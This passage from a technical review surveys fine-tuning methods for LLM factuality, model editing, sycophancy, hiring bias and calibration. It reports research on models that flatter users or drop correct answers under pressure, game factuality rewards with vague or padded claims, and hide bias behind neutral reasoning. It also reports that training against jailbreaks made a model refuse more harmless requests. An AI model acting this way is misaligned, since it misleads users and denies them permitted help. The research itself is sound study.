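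A model that has learned a correction may not use it in every context. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier findings that training on "A is B" doesn't teach a model "B is A". According to *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model may learn a fact but fail to retrieve it when the form of the request changes. A little training on other forms of request helped, even for facts that never appeared in those forms. A developer who tests a correction only with the question used in training could easily miss this failure.

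### Training on factuality scores

A biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so writing a corrected version of each answer is expensive. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, instead trained models to prefer the more accurate of their own answers:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt, such as ten short biographies of the same person.
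2. Use GPT-3.5 to split each answer into single claims.
3. Check each claim against Wikipedia with a small fact-checking model. Alternatively, turn the claim into a question, sample 20 answers to it, and use the share that agree as the claim's score.
4. Average the scores of the claims in each answer.
5. Pair up the answers to each prompt and train the model with DPO to prefer the one with the higher score.

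They tested 7-billion-parameter Llama models on people and medical conditions that weren't in the training data. The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per answer for Llama 2:

| Training | Biographies: right, wrong | Medical answers: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.2, 5.2 | 11.8, 6.8 |
| DPO with Wikipedia checks | 17.1, 2.0 | 12.5, 3.5 |
| DPO with agreement scores | 11.3, 2.1 | 11.4, 4.8 |

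Human raters confirmed the improvement for the older Llama 1. They judged 58% of the claims in its biographies correct before training with checks against Wikipedia, and 85% after.

The model can't have learned new facts about the test subjects, so the training must have changed which claims it makes. This method therefore suits long answers that mix learned facts with guesses, but it can't supply facts the model never learned. The version based on agreement also can't penalise a false claim that the model repeats consistently. For Llama 1, this version raised the number of wrong claims in medical answers from 6.3 to 6.9, although the number of right claims also rose.

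DPO also treats each answer as a whole, so it can reinforce a false claim in the preferred answer. *Mask-DPO* (2025) avoids this by training only on the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer.

A score based on the share of correct claims can reward answers that say very little. An answer with one correct claim scores 100%, while a detailed answer with 45 correct claims out of 50 scores 90%. Vague claims also raise the score, because "she was a scientist" is less likely to be wrong than a date or the name of an employer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) also describes a model that changed the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

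Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this in reinforcement learning with a reward that has three parts. If an answer makes $T$ claims and a web search supports $F$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer}]$$

The first part rewards accuracy, and the added 1 discourages very short answers. The second part rewards detail. The third part adds $\mu$ if a language model rates the answer as better than one from the original model.

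The weight on detail, $\lambda$, can change which answer scores higher. Without the judge's part, an answer with 10 of its 10 claims supported earns 0.93 when $\lambda = 0.01$, and one with 45 of 50 supported earns 0.92. When $\lambda = 0.1$, the longer answer earns 1.27 and the shorter one 1.15.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations, after an initial stage of SFT, and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

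| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

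Rewarding accuracy alone didn't make answers less detailed than the original model's, but it did make them less helpful. Adding a reward for detail improved both factual measures but made the answers even less helpful, because the model padded them with true but less relevant statements. Choosing a model by its factual scores alone would therefore have meant choosing the least helpful one in the table. Chen and colleagues trained their main model with the accuracy reward and the judge's reward, but not the reward for detail.

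About a third of that model's claims still lacked support. The results depend on automatic checkers because human fact-checking was too expensive, but the final tests used different models from those that provided the rewards.

Other methods specify what a good answer should include. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores an answer on the share of its claims that are true and the share of relevant facts it covers. If a good answer needs 20 facts, an answer with one true claim has perfect accuracy but only 5% coverage. The full list of relevant facts is usually unknown, so the method uses a checklist based on verified facts that the base model can already express. This also avoids rewarding the model for claims beyond its knowledge. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) writes a list of required information for each question, using a reference document when one is available.

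### Editing a single fact

*Model editing* changes selected weights to replace one fact, ideally without affecting anything else. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls a fact. The experiments added noise to the subject's name so that the model tended to lose the right answer, then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. States in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, had a strong effect, much of which came from a part of each layer called the *feed-forward module*. The paper's editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix $W$ in this module as a lookup table. The matrix takes in a key $k$, a list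 of numbers representing the subject, and outputs a value $Wk$, a list representing information about the subject.

To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It computes the key $k_*$ for "Space Needle" by averaging the module's internal numbers over short random texts that end with the name.
2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing its general description of the Space Needle.
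3. It changes the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary. The change is a rank-one matrix, which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row.

Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, as intended. For any other key $k$, the output moves by the same difference, $v_* - Wk_*$, multiplied by

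$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

This fraction is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with it. If a rewording of the question produces a key with a fraction of 0.9, that key gets 90% of the change. The edit can therefore carry over to new wordings, but it can also affect other subjects with similar keys.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts, one at a time, into the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that shared the original answer, that answer remained more probable than the new one in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning inserted the facts about as well, but reduced this last figure to 10.3%.

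However, this test checks only which of two answers is more probable. An edited model can pass it without ever writing the new answer.

### Consequences that an edit misses

When one fact changes, related facts usually should too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these *ripple effects*. For example, an edit that makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp should also make Jack the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. They tested three editing methods on 5,000 edits and found that the methods often changed the chosen fact but not its consequences.

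*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rank-one edit can fail when a question requires combining the edited fact with another fact. Suppose a developer edits a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is the world's tallest building. When asked which country contains the world's tallest building, the model should now answer France. But it can still give the old answer, the United Arab Emirates, even if it names the Eiffel Tower as the tallest building and places the tower in France.

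They tested GPT-J on about 600 questions that require two facts. Some edits changed the first fact, as in this example. Others changed the second, for instance by moving the Burj Khalifa to Spain:

| Fact edited | Layer edited | Edited fact right | Other fact right | Two-step question right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 92.5% | 90.8% | 28.3% |
| First | 20 | 31.7% | 91.2% | 3.3% |
| Second | 5 | 79.7% | 74.9% | 3.9% |
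| Second | 20 | 28.1% | 77.4% | 10.0% |

With the first fact edited in layer 5, the model must have known both facts for at least 83% of the questions, but it combined them correctly for only 28.3%.

The order of the layers explains some of these failures. To answer which country the tallest building is in, the model has to identify the building before it can look up the country. If the edit about the Burj Khalifa's location is in layer 5 and the model identifies the building in layer 10, layer 5 has already run by the time the model needs the edited fact. He et al. therefore wrote the same fact into six layers, which raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%. But in a separate test, the share of neighbouring facts that stayed unchanged fell from 76.3% to 17.0%.

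These models had to answer immediately. *MQuAKE* (2023) found that GPT-J used edited facts much better when it wrote out the intermediate steps, so current reasoning models may handle the consequences of an edited fact better than these results suggest.

### Realistic tests of editing

Researchers have often reported success rates close to 100% for model editing. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on questions that Llama 2 7B had originally answered incorrectly. When they edited the model separately for each question, it answered only 38.5% correctly, compared with about 96% in standard editing tests.

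The difference came mostly from how the standard tests work. They typically use the same prompt for editing and testing, and give credit for partly correct answers. They also use *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct preceding tokens. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model gets the first name wrong, it is still given "Horacio" before it predicts the surname. Finally, the tests cut the output off at the length of the right answer, which hides any false text the model would have written next.

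Yang and colleagues measured these effects on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B. Each row below adds one change to the row above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and WISE stores edits in a separate memory:

| Test | ROME | FT-M | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard editing test | 98.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Instructions precede the question | 93.0% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 85.1% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
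| A second model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

Letting the model decide when to stop caused the largest drop for all three methods. One edited model correctly answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on April 1st, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Another gave the right name and kept repeating it. Some of these failures therefore occur because the model doesn't stop, not because it gets the fact wrong, but users would still see them.

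Repeated edits did much more damage. After 1,000 consecutive edits, ROME's success rate was 0.1% on each of three models. FT-M had the highest success rates, at 53.1%, 45.4% and 22.9%, but it scored only 7.2%, 20.4% and 0.4% on preserving unrelated answers. None of these methods worked for a steady stream of corrections. Editing might suit one isolated fact with few consequences, provided the developer tests the model's full answers afterwards. Meng and colleagues intended ROME mainly as a tool for studying how models store facts.

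### When to retrieve a source instead

A system can search a collection of documents and put the relevant passages in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. This suits facts that change often, such as prices or officeholders, and facts too obscure for the model to have learned. A developer can correct a document once without affecting the model's other knowledge, and users can check the source.

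Models also seem to reason better with facts in the prompt than with facts added to their weights. Cohen and colleagues found that stating the new fact in the prompt handled ripple effects better than any editing method they tested, although it still left many errors. The earlier work cited in *The Future of Facts* also found that models generalised better from information in the prompt than from fine-tuning, for example when a question reversed the original statement.

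Models that use retrieval can still make factual errors. If the search returns the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it, as *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) points out. In the TruthRL experiments, models often answered wrongly even with documents in the prompt, but training with an accuracy reward gave them more right answers. Fine-tuning can therefore still help a model that has access to sources.

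## Fine-tuning to correct systematic biases

A *systematic bias* is an error that depends on a feature of the prompt that should make no difference, such as the user's opinion, a job applicant's name or the order of the answer options. For example, a model may answer C when asked directly but B when the user says they prefer B. Correcting false facts one at a time doesn't help with such a bias. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly can't expose it, so researchers have to change the prompt.

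### Measuring bias with paired prompts

A paired test asks the same question twice and changes only the feature suspected of causing the bias. For sycophancy, the clean prompt contains just the question and its options, and the cued prompt adds a line such as "I think the answer is B", where B is wrong. The *flip rate* is the share of the model's correct answers to clean prompts that change to B when the cue is added. Questions the model gets wrong without the cue are left out so that ordinary ignorance isn't counted as an effect of the cue. For hiring, the two prompts contain the same résumé under different names, and researchers compare how often the model recommends an interview.

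A flip rate mixes the strength of the cue with how firmly the model held its answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two. They measure the model's lead for the right answer over the suggested wrong one, and how much of that lead the cue removes:

$$\text{gap} = \log \frac{p(\text{right})}{p(\text{suggested})}, \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{clean}} - \text{gap}_{\text{cued}}$$

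A model switches to the answer a cue suggests only if the cue's push is at least as large as the clean gap, which is the difference in natural log-probability between the right answer and the suggested one without the cue. Suppose a cue pushes two models equally, by 2. A model that gives the right answer 90% probability and the suggested one 5% has a gap of 2.9, so it keeps its answer. A model that gives them 60% and 30% has a gap of 0.7, so it switches.

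Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's top answer over its second choice by between two and twenty. A finished assistant can therefore change its answer less often than its base model just because it is more confident, and the same confidence makes it harder to correct when it is wrong.

Some of the shift toward a suggested answer also has nothing to do with anyone's opinion. Merely mentioning that B was one of the options had at least half the effect of saying that a professor had chosen B. Models may also change their answers in conversation without any pressure. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) wrote a verdict on a moral question into the model's side of a conversation and then had the user make a neutral remark. An early version of OLMo 3 7B abandoned the verdict 46% of the time. They therefore count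 only the additional changes when the user disagrees.

### Consistency training

One way to remove a bias is to fine-tune on questions with random user opinions attached and the correct answer as the target. This requires an answer key. *Consistency training* uses the model's own answer to the clean prompt instead:

1. The model answers a clean question.
2. The developer adds a misleading cue to the question, such as a stated preference for a wrong option.
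3. The developer fine-tunes the model to give its original answer to the cued question.

This version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), trains on outputs with the ordinary SFT loss. If the model's answer to the clean prompt is wrong, BCT doesn't correct it and instead trains the model to give that wrong answer consistently.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method that trains on the model's internal activations, called activation consistency training (ACT). Let $h_{t,l}$ be the list of numbers that layer $l$ produces at token $t$, and let $h^0_{t,l}$ be the same list in the original model. The loss is the average over layers and tokens of

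$$\left\| h_{t,l}(\text{cued prompt}) - h^0_{t,l}(\text{clean prompt}) \right\|^2$$

The average covers only the ending that both prompts share, because training on every position made the model behave erratically. ACT teaches the model to process the question as if the cue weren't there, without training it on any answers.

Before trying ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could work. They ran Gemma 2 2B on cued questions while copying in its activations from the clean versions. This raised the share of questions on which the model avoided the suggested wrong answer from 49% to 86%. ACT, which is meant to train the same change into the weights, reached only 64%.

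They trained on science and reasoning questions and tested on MMLU. The table gives the share of cued questions on which each model avoided the suggested wrong answer, followed by its accuracy on clean questions:

| Training | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0%, 90.3% | 67.8%, 81.4% |
| BCT (outputs) | 89.2%, 89.1% | 79.5%, 82.3% |
| ACT (activations) | 86.7%, 87.8% | 80.1%, 83.3% |
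| DPO | 73.0%, 89.6% | 72.5%, 82.9% |
| SFT on GPT-3.5's answers | 81.4%, 66.4% | 73.0%, 79.7% |

On Gemini, which answered without reasoning first, BCT produced a small but clear improvement and may have slightly reduced accuracy. ACT's improvement was within noise, but it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, more than noise would explain. Both methods worked much better on Gemma, which was more sycophantic before fine-tuning.

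Some of Gemini's remaining errors aren't caused by sycophancy. The model got 9.7% of clean questions wrong, so if the suggested answers were random wrong options, it would have chosen them about 3% of the time without any suggestion. On that assumption, the suggestions account for about 11 of the original 14 percentage points, and BCT removed roughly a third of those 11.

Using the model's own answers as targets also preserved its abilities. SFT on answers from GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, cut Gemini's accuracy to 66.4%. DPO trained Gemini to prefer its own clean answers over its cued ones, but made it more sycophantic. But on Gemma 2 2B, DPO did better than either consistency method, so results from a small model may not hold for a large one.

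### When the cue moves

A correction that works on one form of a cue may not work on another. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT and two related methods, always placing the user's suggestion before the question. On new questions with the suggestion in the same place, every method removed at least 80% of the answer flips. When the suggestion came after the answer options, ACT and a method that matches attention patterns removed only 14% to 28% of them.

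The strength of the suggestions doesn't explain why their position mattered. Among suggestions that had originally been about equally effective in both positions, ACT on Llama still removed 82% of flips when the suggestion came before the options and 17% when it came after. The earlier BCT recipe varied the cue's position during training, which seems a sensible precaution. The corrections also transferred less well to other kinds of cue, such as worked examples with wrong answers.

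A reinforcement learning method seemed to make Gemma resist suggestions in every position, but this was partly due to a bias toward answering D. The trained model answered D to 54% of clean questions, and a model that usually answers D will ignore most suggestions of A, B or C. Under a stricter count that allowed for this bias, the method removed only 18% of flips when the suggestion came just after the options. Developers can detect such a bias by reordering the options and checking whether the model keeps the same answer rather than the same letter.

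Irpan and colleagues concluded that BCT and ACT work differently inside the model, because BCT didn't bring the activations closer together and ACT hardly reduced BCT's loss. But Gupta and colleagues found a similarity in the attention heads. In the original models, a few heads carry the cue's influence to the answer. After training with any of the methods, resetting those heads to their values on the clean prompt still corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues. Training evidently weakened the cue's influence without removing the mechanism that carries it.

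### A reward without an answer key

Reinforcement learning can also reduce sycophancy without labels. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, adapted the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method designed to get honest answers from people when nobody can check those answers.

The model answers the same true-or-false question many times, with a user's opinion in the prompt. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of what share of the other responses will answer "true". The answer scores $\ln(\bar x / \bar y)$, where $\bar x$ is the actual share of responses that give that answer and $\bar y$ is the average prediction of that share. The response also gets a separate score for the accuracy of its prediction. If 60% of responses answer "true" but the average prediction was 45%, "true" scores $\ln(0.60/0.45)$, or 0.29, and "false"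 scores $\ln(0.40/0.55)$, or −0.32.

The reward therefore favours answers that are more common than expected, rather than the most common ones. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in large groups an honest answer earns a higher reward on average than a sycophantic one, if the responses behave like rational agents who treat their own answer as evidence about the others. That is a strong assumption about a language model, but in practice the method reduced the flip rate from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%.

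SFT on labelled examples did about as well with much less computation, so the method mainly suits cases where labels are scarce. Like consistency training, the method can't correct a false belief that the model holds without any pressure.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes models sycophantic, and the answer affects which stage developers should try to correct. The usual explanation is preference training, since people often prefer responses that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem to the preference data and proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. This requires a detector of agreement that stays reliable as the model learns to earn a higher reward.

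*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three open models with published versions from each stage of training. The tests measured whether each model abandoned correct answers, agreed with opinions and flattered people who asked for advice. In all nine combinations of model and test, the SFT version scored at least 92% as high as the version after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

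However, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that preference training more than doubled sycophancy in one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. The table puts their result, from simple objections to correct answers, beside the three from Yang and colleagues:

| Test of OLMo 3 7B | After SFT | After DPO | Final model, after RLVR |
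|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after a simple objection | 12% | 32% | About the same |
| Drops a correct answer after escalating rebuttals | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

The two findings are compatible because the tests apply different pressure. The simple objections mostly amount to "That's wrong", while the rebuttals escalate to justifications and citations. A model may give way to a citation after SFT but only give way to a bare objection after DPO.

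The figure of 92% also understates the effect of preference training on the opinion test, where a model with no tendency to agree would score about 50%. Tülu 3's score rose from 84.8% to 92.0% during preference training, so SFT accounts for 83% of the final tendency when measured from 50%, rather than 92%. For OLMo 3, the largest increase on this test came from RLVR, which doesn't use preferences.

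Blank and colleagues traced the increase in OLMo 3's sycophancy to the models that wrote its preference data. For half the data, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer, and DPO apparently taught OLMo 3 this tendency along with the larger model's better quality. Training on those pairs alone led to a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses, the rate was 0.6%.

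None of the preference data contained an obvious example of sycophancy, and deleting the examples that seemed most responsible hardly helped. A penalty for agreement might not have helped either, because only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact. It is more practical to test models before using them to write the data. The same applies to Tülu 3. Its original preference training slightly reduced sycophancy, but retraining it on responses from the two Qwen models more than doubled the rate.

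Yang and colleagues recommend starting earlier, with the data for pretraining and SFT. Their models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training, and the datasets that most strongly activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy were all SFT datasets. This evidence is suggestive rather than causal. Much of the SFT data came from other models that had been through preference training, so preferences may still be an indirect source of sycophancy.

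Results for base models are even harder to reconcile. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, compared five base models with the assistants built from them. Four of the base models flipped on less than 5% as many questions as their assistants did. But these are counts rather than rates, so a base model would also have a low count if it rarely answered the clean questions correctly. The fifth, Qwen2.5, flipped on more questions than its assistant did, possibly because its pretraining data included text written by earlier Qwen assistants.

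Yao and colleagues suggest that the word "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. Every base model they tested gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Later training mostly preserved this difference. But when a user objected without giving a reason, base models largely kept their answers, while every later version changed its answer more often. In Tülu 3, this increase appeared after SFT, and DPO then reduced it. Developers can therefore try to correct the tendency to yield to unsupported objections during later training. Sensitivity to claims in the prompt is already present in base models, and removing it could also make a model worse at using documents.

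Huang and Cai followed 30 series of models through 741 versions and found that most gave way to users before any SFT or preference training. Before the developers of OLMo 3 7B added instruction data to pretraining, opposing the model's verdict made it 24 percentage points more likely to change that verdict. Soon afterwards, the increase was 59 points. Across the series, later training typically changed how much models gave way overall by only about 11 points, in either direction.

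The base model and other assistants built from it were poor predictors of which questions a model would give way to users on. The model's own version after DPO predicted most of these questions. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the fifth of questions on which the DPO version was most vulnerable overlapped by 90% with the corresponding fifth for the final model, compared with 50% for a related assistant. Developers should therefore collect examples of sycophancy for corrective training from a late version of the same model.

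### Social bias

Fine-tuning against social bias usually tries to break the link between a person's group and the desired output. With *balanced* data, each group has the same mix of outcomes, so a name doesn't help the model predict who gets an interview. With *counterfactual* data, the developer copies an example and changes only the name or pronouns, keeping the same target. If every résumé is paired this way, the training loss is lowest when the model ignores the name.

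This is close to consistency training, except that there may be no clean prompt. Suppose a model recommends 60% of applicants with one set of names and 50% with another. Copying its decisions from one group to the other would remove the gap, but the developer must still choose the shared rate. Removing names from the résumés first would give a more neutral target. In either case, the training covers only the features the developer thought to change.

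Passing an explicit test of bias doesn't show that the correction was complete. Bai and colleagues (2025) found that models that pass such tests can still associate words in biased ways and make biased decisions in simulated scenarios.

Realistic detail can also bring back a bias that seemed to be gone. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models pairs of résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender, and told them not to discriminate. In a simple setting, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini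 2.5 Flash.

The models justified their decisions in neutral terms, so the bias did not show in their written reasoning. Removing names wasn't enough to prevent bias, since some models became biased when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college.

Editing the models' internal activations worked better than instructions. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations over texts about each group and took the difference as a direction $u$, scaled to length one. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activation $v$ along that direction to the midpoint between the groups, $b$:

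$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

The edit gave the model's activations the same value along that direction for every candidate. The directions came from simple synthetic texts, but the edit still reduced the gaps on real résumés to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. It lowered MMLU scores by less than half a point for two open models and by 1 to 3.7 points for the Gemma 3 models. The edit requires access to the activations, so a company that uses a closed model can't apply it.

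The corrections that failed here were instructions, so the study doesn't show that balanced or counterfactual training would also fail. It does show how to test such training, using full job descriptions, selective hiring and indirect clues that were all absent from the training data. Earlier attempts to remove bias might explain the direction of the gaps, but Karvonen and Marks can't determine this because they tested only finished models.

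### Overcorrection

An applicant's name should never affect a hiring decision, but a user's opinion is sometimes good evidence. A model that avoids sycophancy by ignoring every user's opinion also ignores users who are right.

How far a model should move depends on its own confidence and on how reliable the user is. Suppose the model gives option A 60% and option B 30%, and the user says B. If such users are right 70% of the time and otherwise pick one of the three wrong options at random, the odds of B against A become

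$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.1} = 3.5$$

The model should switch. If it had given A 95% and B 2%, the odds would still favour A by about seven to one, and it should stay with A. This assumes that the user's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. An overconfident model will wrongly stay with A even if it weighs the user's opinion correctly, because it starts from 95% when it should start from 60%.

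Most of the models that Yao and colleagues tested didn't stick to their most certain answers in conversation. When the user named a wrong alternative, OLMo 2 changed all of its most certain answers. Qwen2.5's assistant changed nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones, so later training doesn't have to remove the link between a model's certainty and whether it keeps its answer.

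Consistency training doesn't teach a model to judge whether a suggestion is right. When Gupta and colleagues compared four methods, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, even on the same questions. This is because the loss is lowest when the model ignores the suggestion. Some of the training suggestions were correct, but the target was still the answer the model gave without the suggestion, which often disagreed with them. Making the target depend on whether the suggestion was right mostly weakened the correction.

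When a user says only "I think it's B", a model can arguably ignore it whether or not B is right, because the user has given no evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, agree that a model should update based on the support for a claim rather than on whether it turns out to be true. But they found that less sycophantic models also responded less to well-supported claims. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When an apparently reliable source, such as a textbook, gave the answer, the rates were 27% and 98%.

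Half of those answers were wrong, so Opus 5's low rate includes some useful scepticism. It may also have been more confident to begin with. Comparing each model with and without instructions against deferring to users avoids that problem. The instructions reduced deference to reliable sources as well as to users, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models). Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference, which suggests that it doesn't defer only to please the user.

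Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found the same trade-off in training. They used DPO to teach models to keep right answers under pressure, to correct wrong answers when given evidence, or to do both. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table shows the change in percentage points in how often it gave way to pressure, followed by the change in how often it accepted evidence:

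| Training data | PopQA (obscure facts) | EX-FEVER (fact-checking) | AQuA (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure | −41.9, +9.6 | −32.9, −53.7 | −25.9, −18.3 |
| Accepting evidence | −26.4, +11.5 | +4.2, −12.5 | +11.7, +15.0 |
| Both | −46.9, +13.5 | −26.4, +0.9 | +11.1, +7.3 |

On EX-FEVER, training the model only to resist pressure made it much worse at accepting a passage that showed it was wrong. Training it both to resist pressure and to accept such passages prevented this, but made it give way to pressure more often in mathematics. Across four models and four datasets, the combined training improved both behaviours in 9 of 16 cases. It did worst on Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave way to pressure before training, so a developer should check that a model has the problem before trying to correct it.

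Training against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, has a similar drawback. Irpan and colleagues used BCT to reduce the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also answered fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious. On one test, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The researchers expect that adding such requests to the training data would help.

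Rewarding better reasoning may reduce the trade-off. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes SMART, which trains a model on reasoning that resists unsupported opinions. The test for overcorrection used 1,000 questions that the models had answered wrongly. A hesitant user then suggested the right answer to each. A Qwen model trained with SMART accepted 79.6% of these corrections, more than with any other method tested.

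How much a model can write before answering also affects how it responds to pushback. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that even an objection with no new information can lead a model to find its own mistake if it can reason before answering. Many of the experiments above, including those by Yao and colleagues and the comparison of consistency methods, read only a single letter from the model. They may therefore exaggerate the harm from pushback, and miss some of the benefit, for models that reason before they reply.

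## What trained confidence tracks on unfamiliar tasks

Corrections for miscalibration often weaken when the subject changes, just as corrections for sycophancy often do when the cue moves. Both RLCR and the method of Finlay and colleagues left large calibration errors on SimpleQA, and the models that Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned became less calibrated on TruthfulQA. An error limit set on grade-school mathematics failed on competition problems. Researchers call a difference between the data used for a correction and the data the model meets afterwards *distribution shift*. How well a correction holds up under this shift depends on what information the model has learned to base its confidence on.

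### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models, most with three to nine billion parameters, to predict their accuracy on a question before answering it. They used five datasets: medical exam questions (MedMCQA), and four-option and ten-option versions of both MMLU-Pro and a set of arithmetic problems such as 48,213 × 87.

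They split each dataset by topic. The medical models, for example, trained on 18 topics, including surgery and pharmacology, and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. The arithmetic topics were much more similar to each other. The test set was multiplication by a single digit, while the training set included multiplication by larger numbers and addition of single digits.

The models answered with one letter and no reasoning, so the researchers could read the exact probability of every option instead of sampling answers. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability of the right option. With $M$ options whose probabilities have entropy $H$, they defined output consistency as

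$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

This is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one.

They then added a small set of trainable weights and a linear probe to a copy of each model, and trained the copy to predict the original model's accuracy. On the test topics, the correlation with accuracy rose from only 0.04 for the models' stated confidence before training to 0.73 for the probe's confidence after training. Some of this gain may come from using a probe, since a probe can often predict errors better than a stated number can, even on an unmodified model.

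### Accuracy on similar questions, consistency elsewhere

What the trained confidence followed depended on the dataset. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B on four-option questions:

| Test questions | Confidence and accuracy | Confidence and output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The difference matters most when a model always gives the same wrong answer. Suppose it gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its consistency is 0.88 either way, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. On the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B had high confidence on many questions where its accuracy was close to zero. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, but its accuracy did on many questions.

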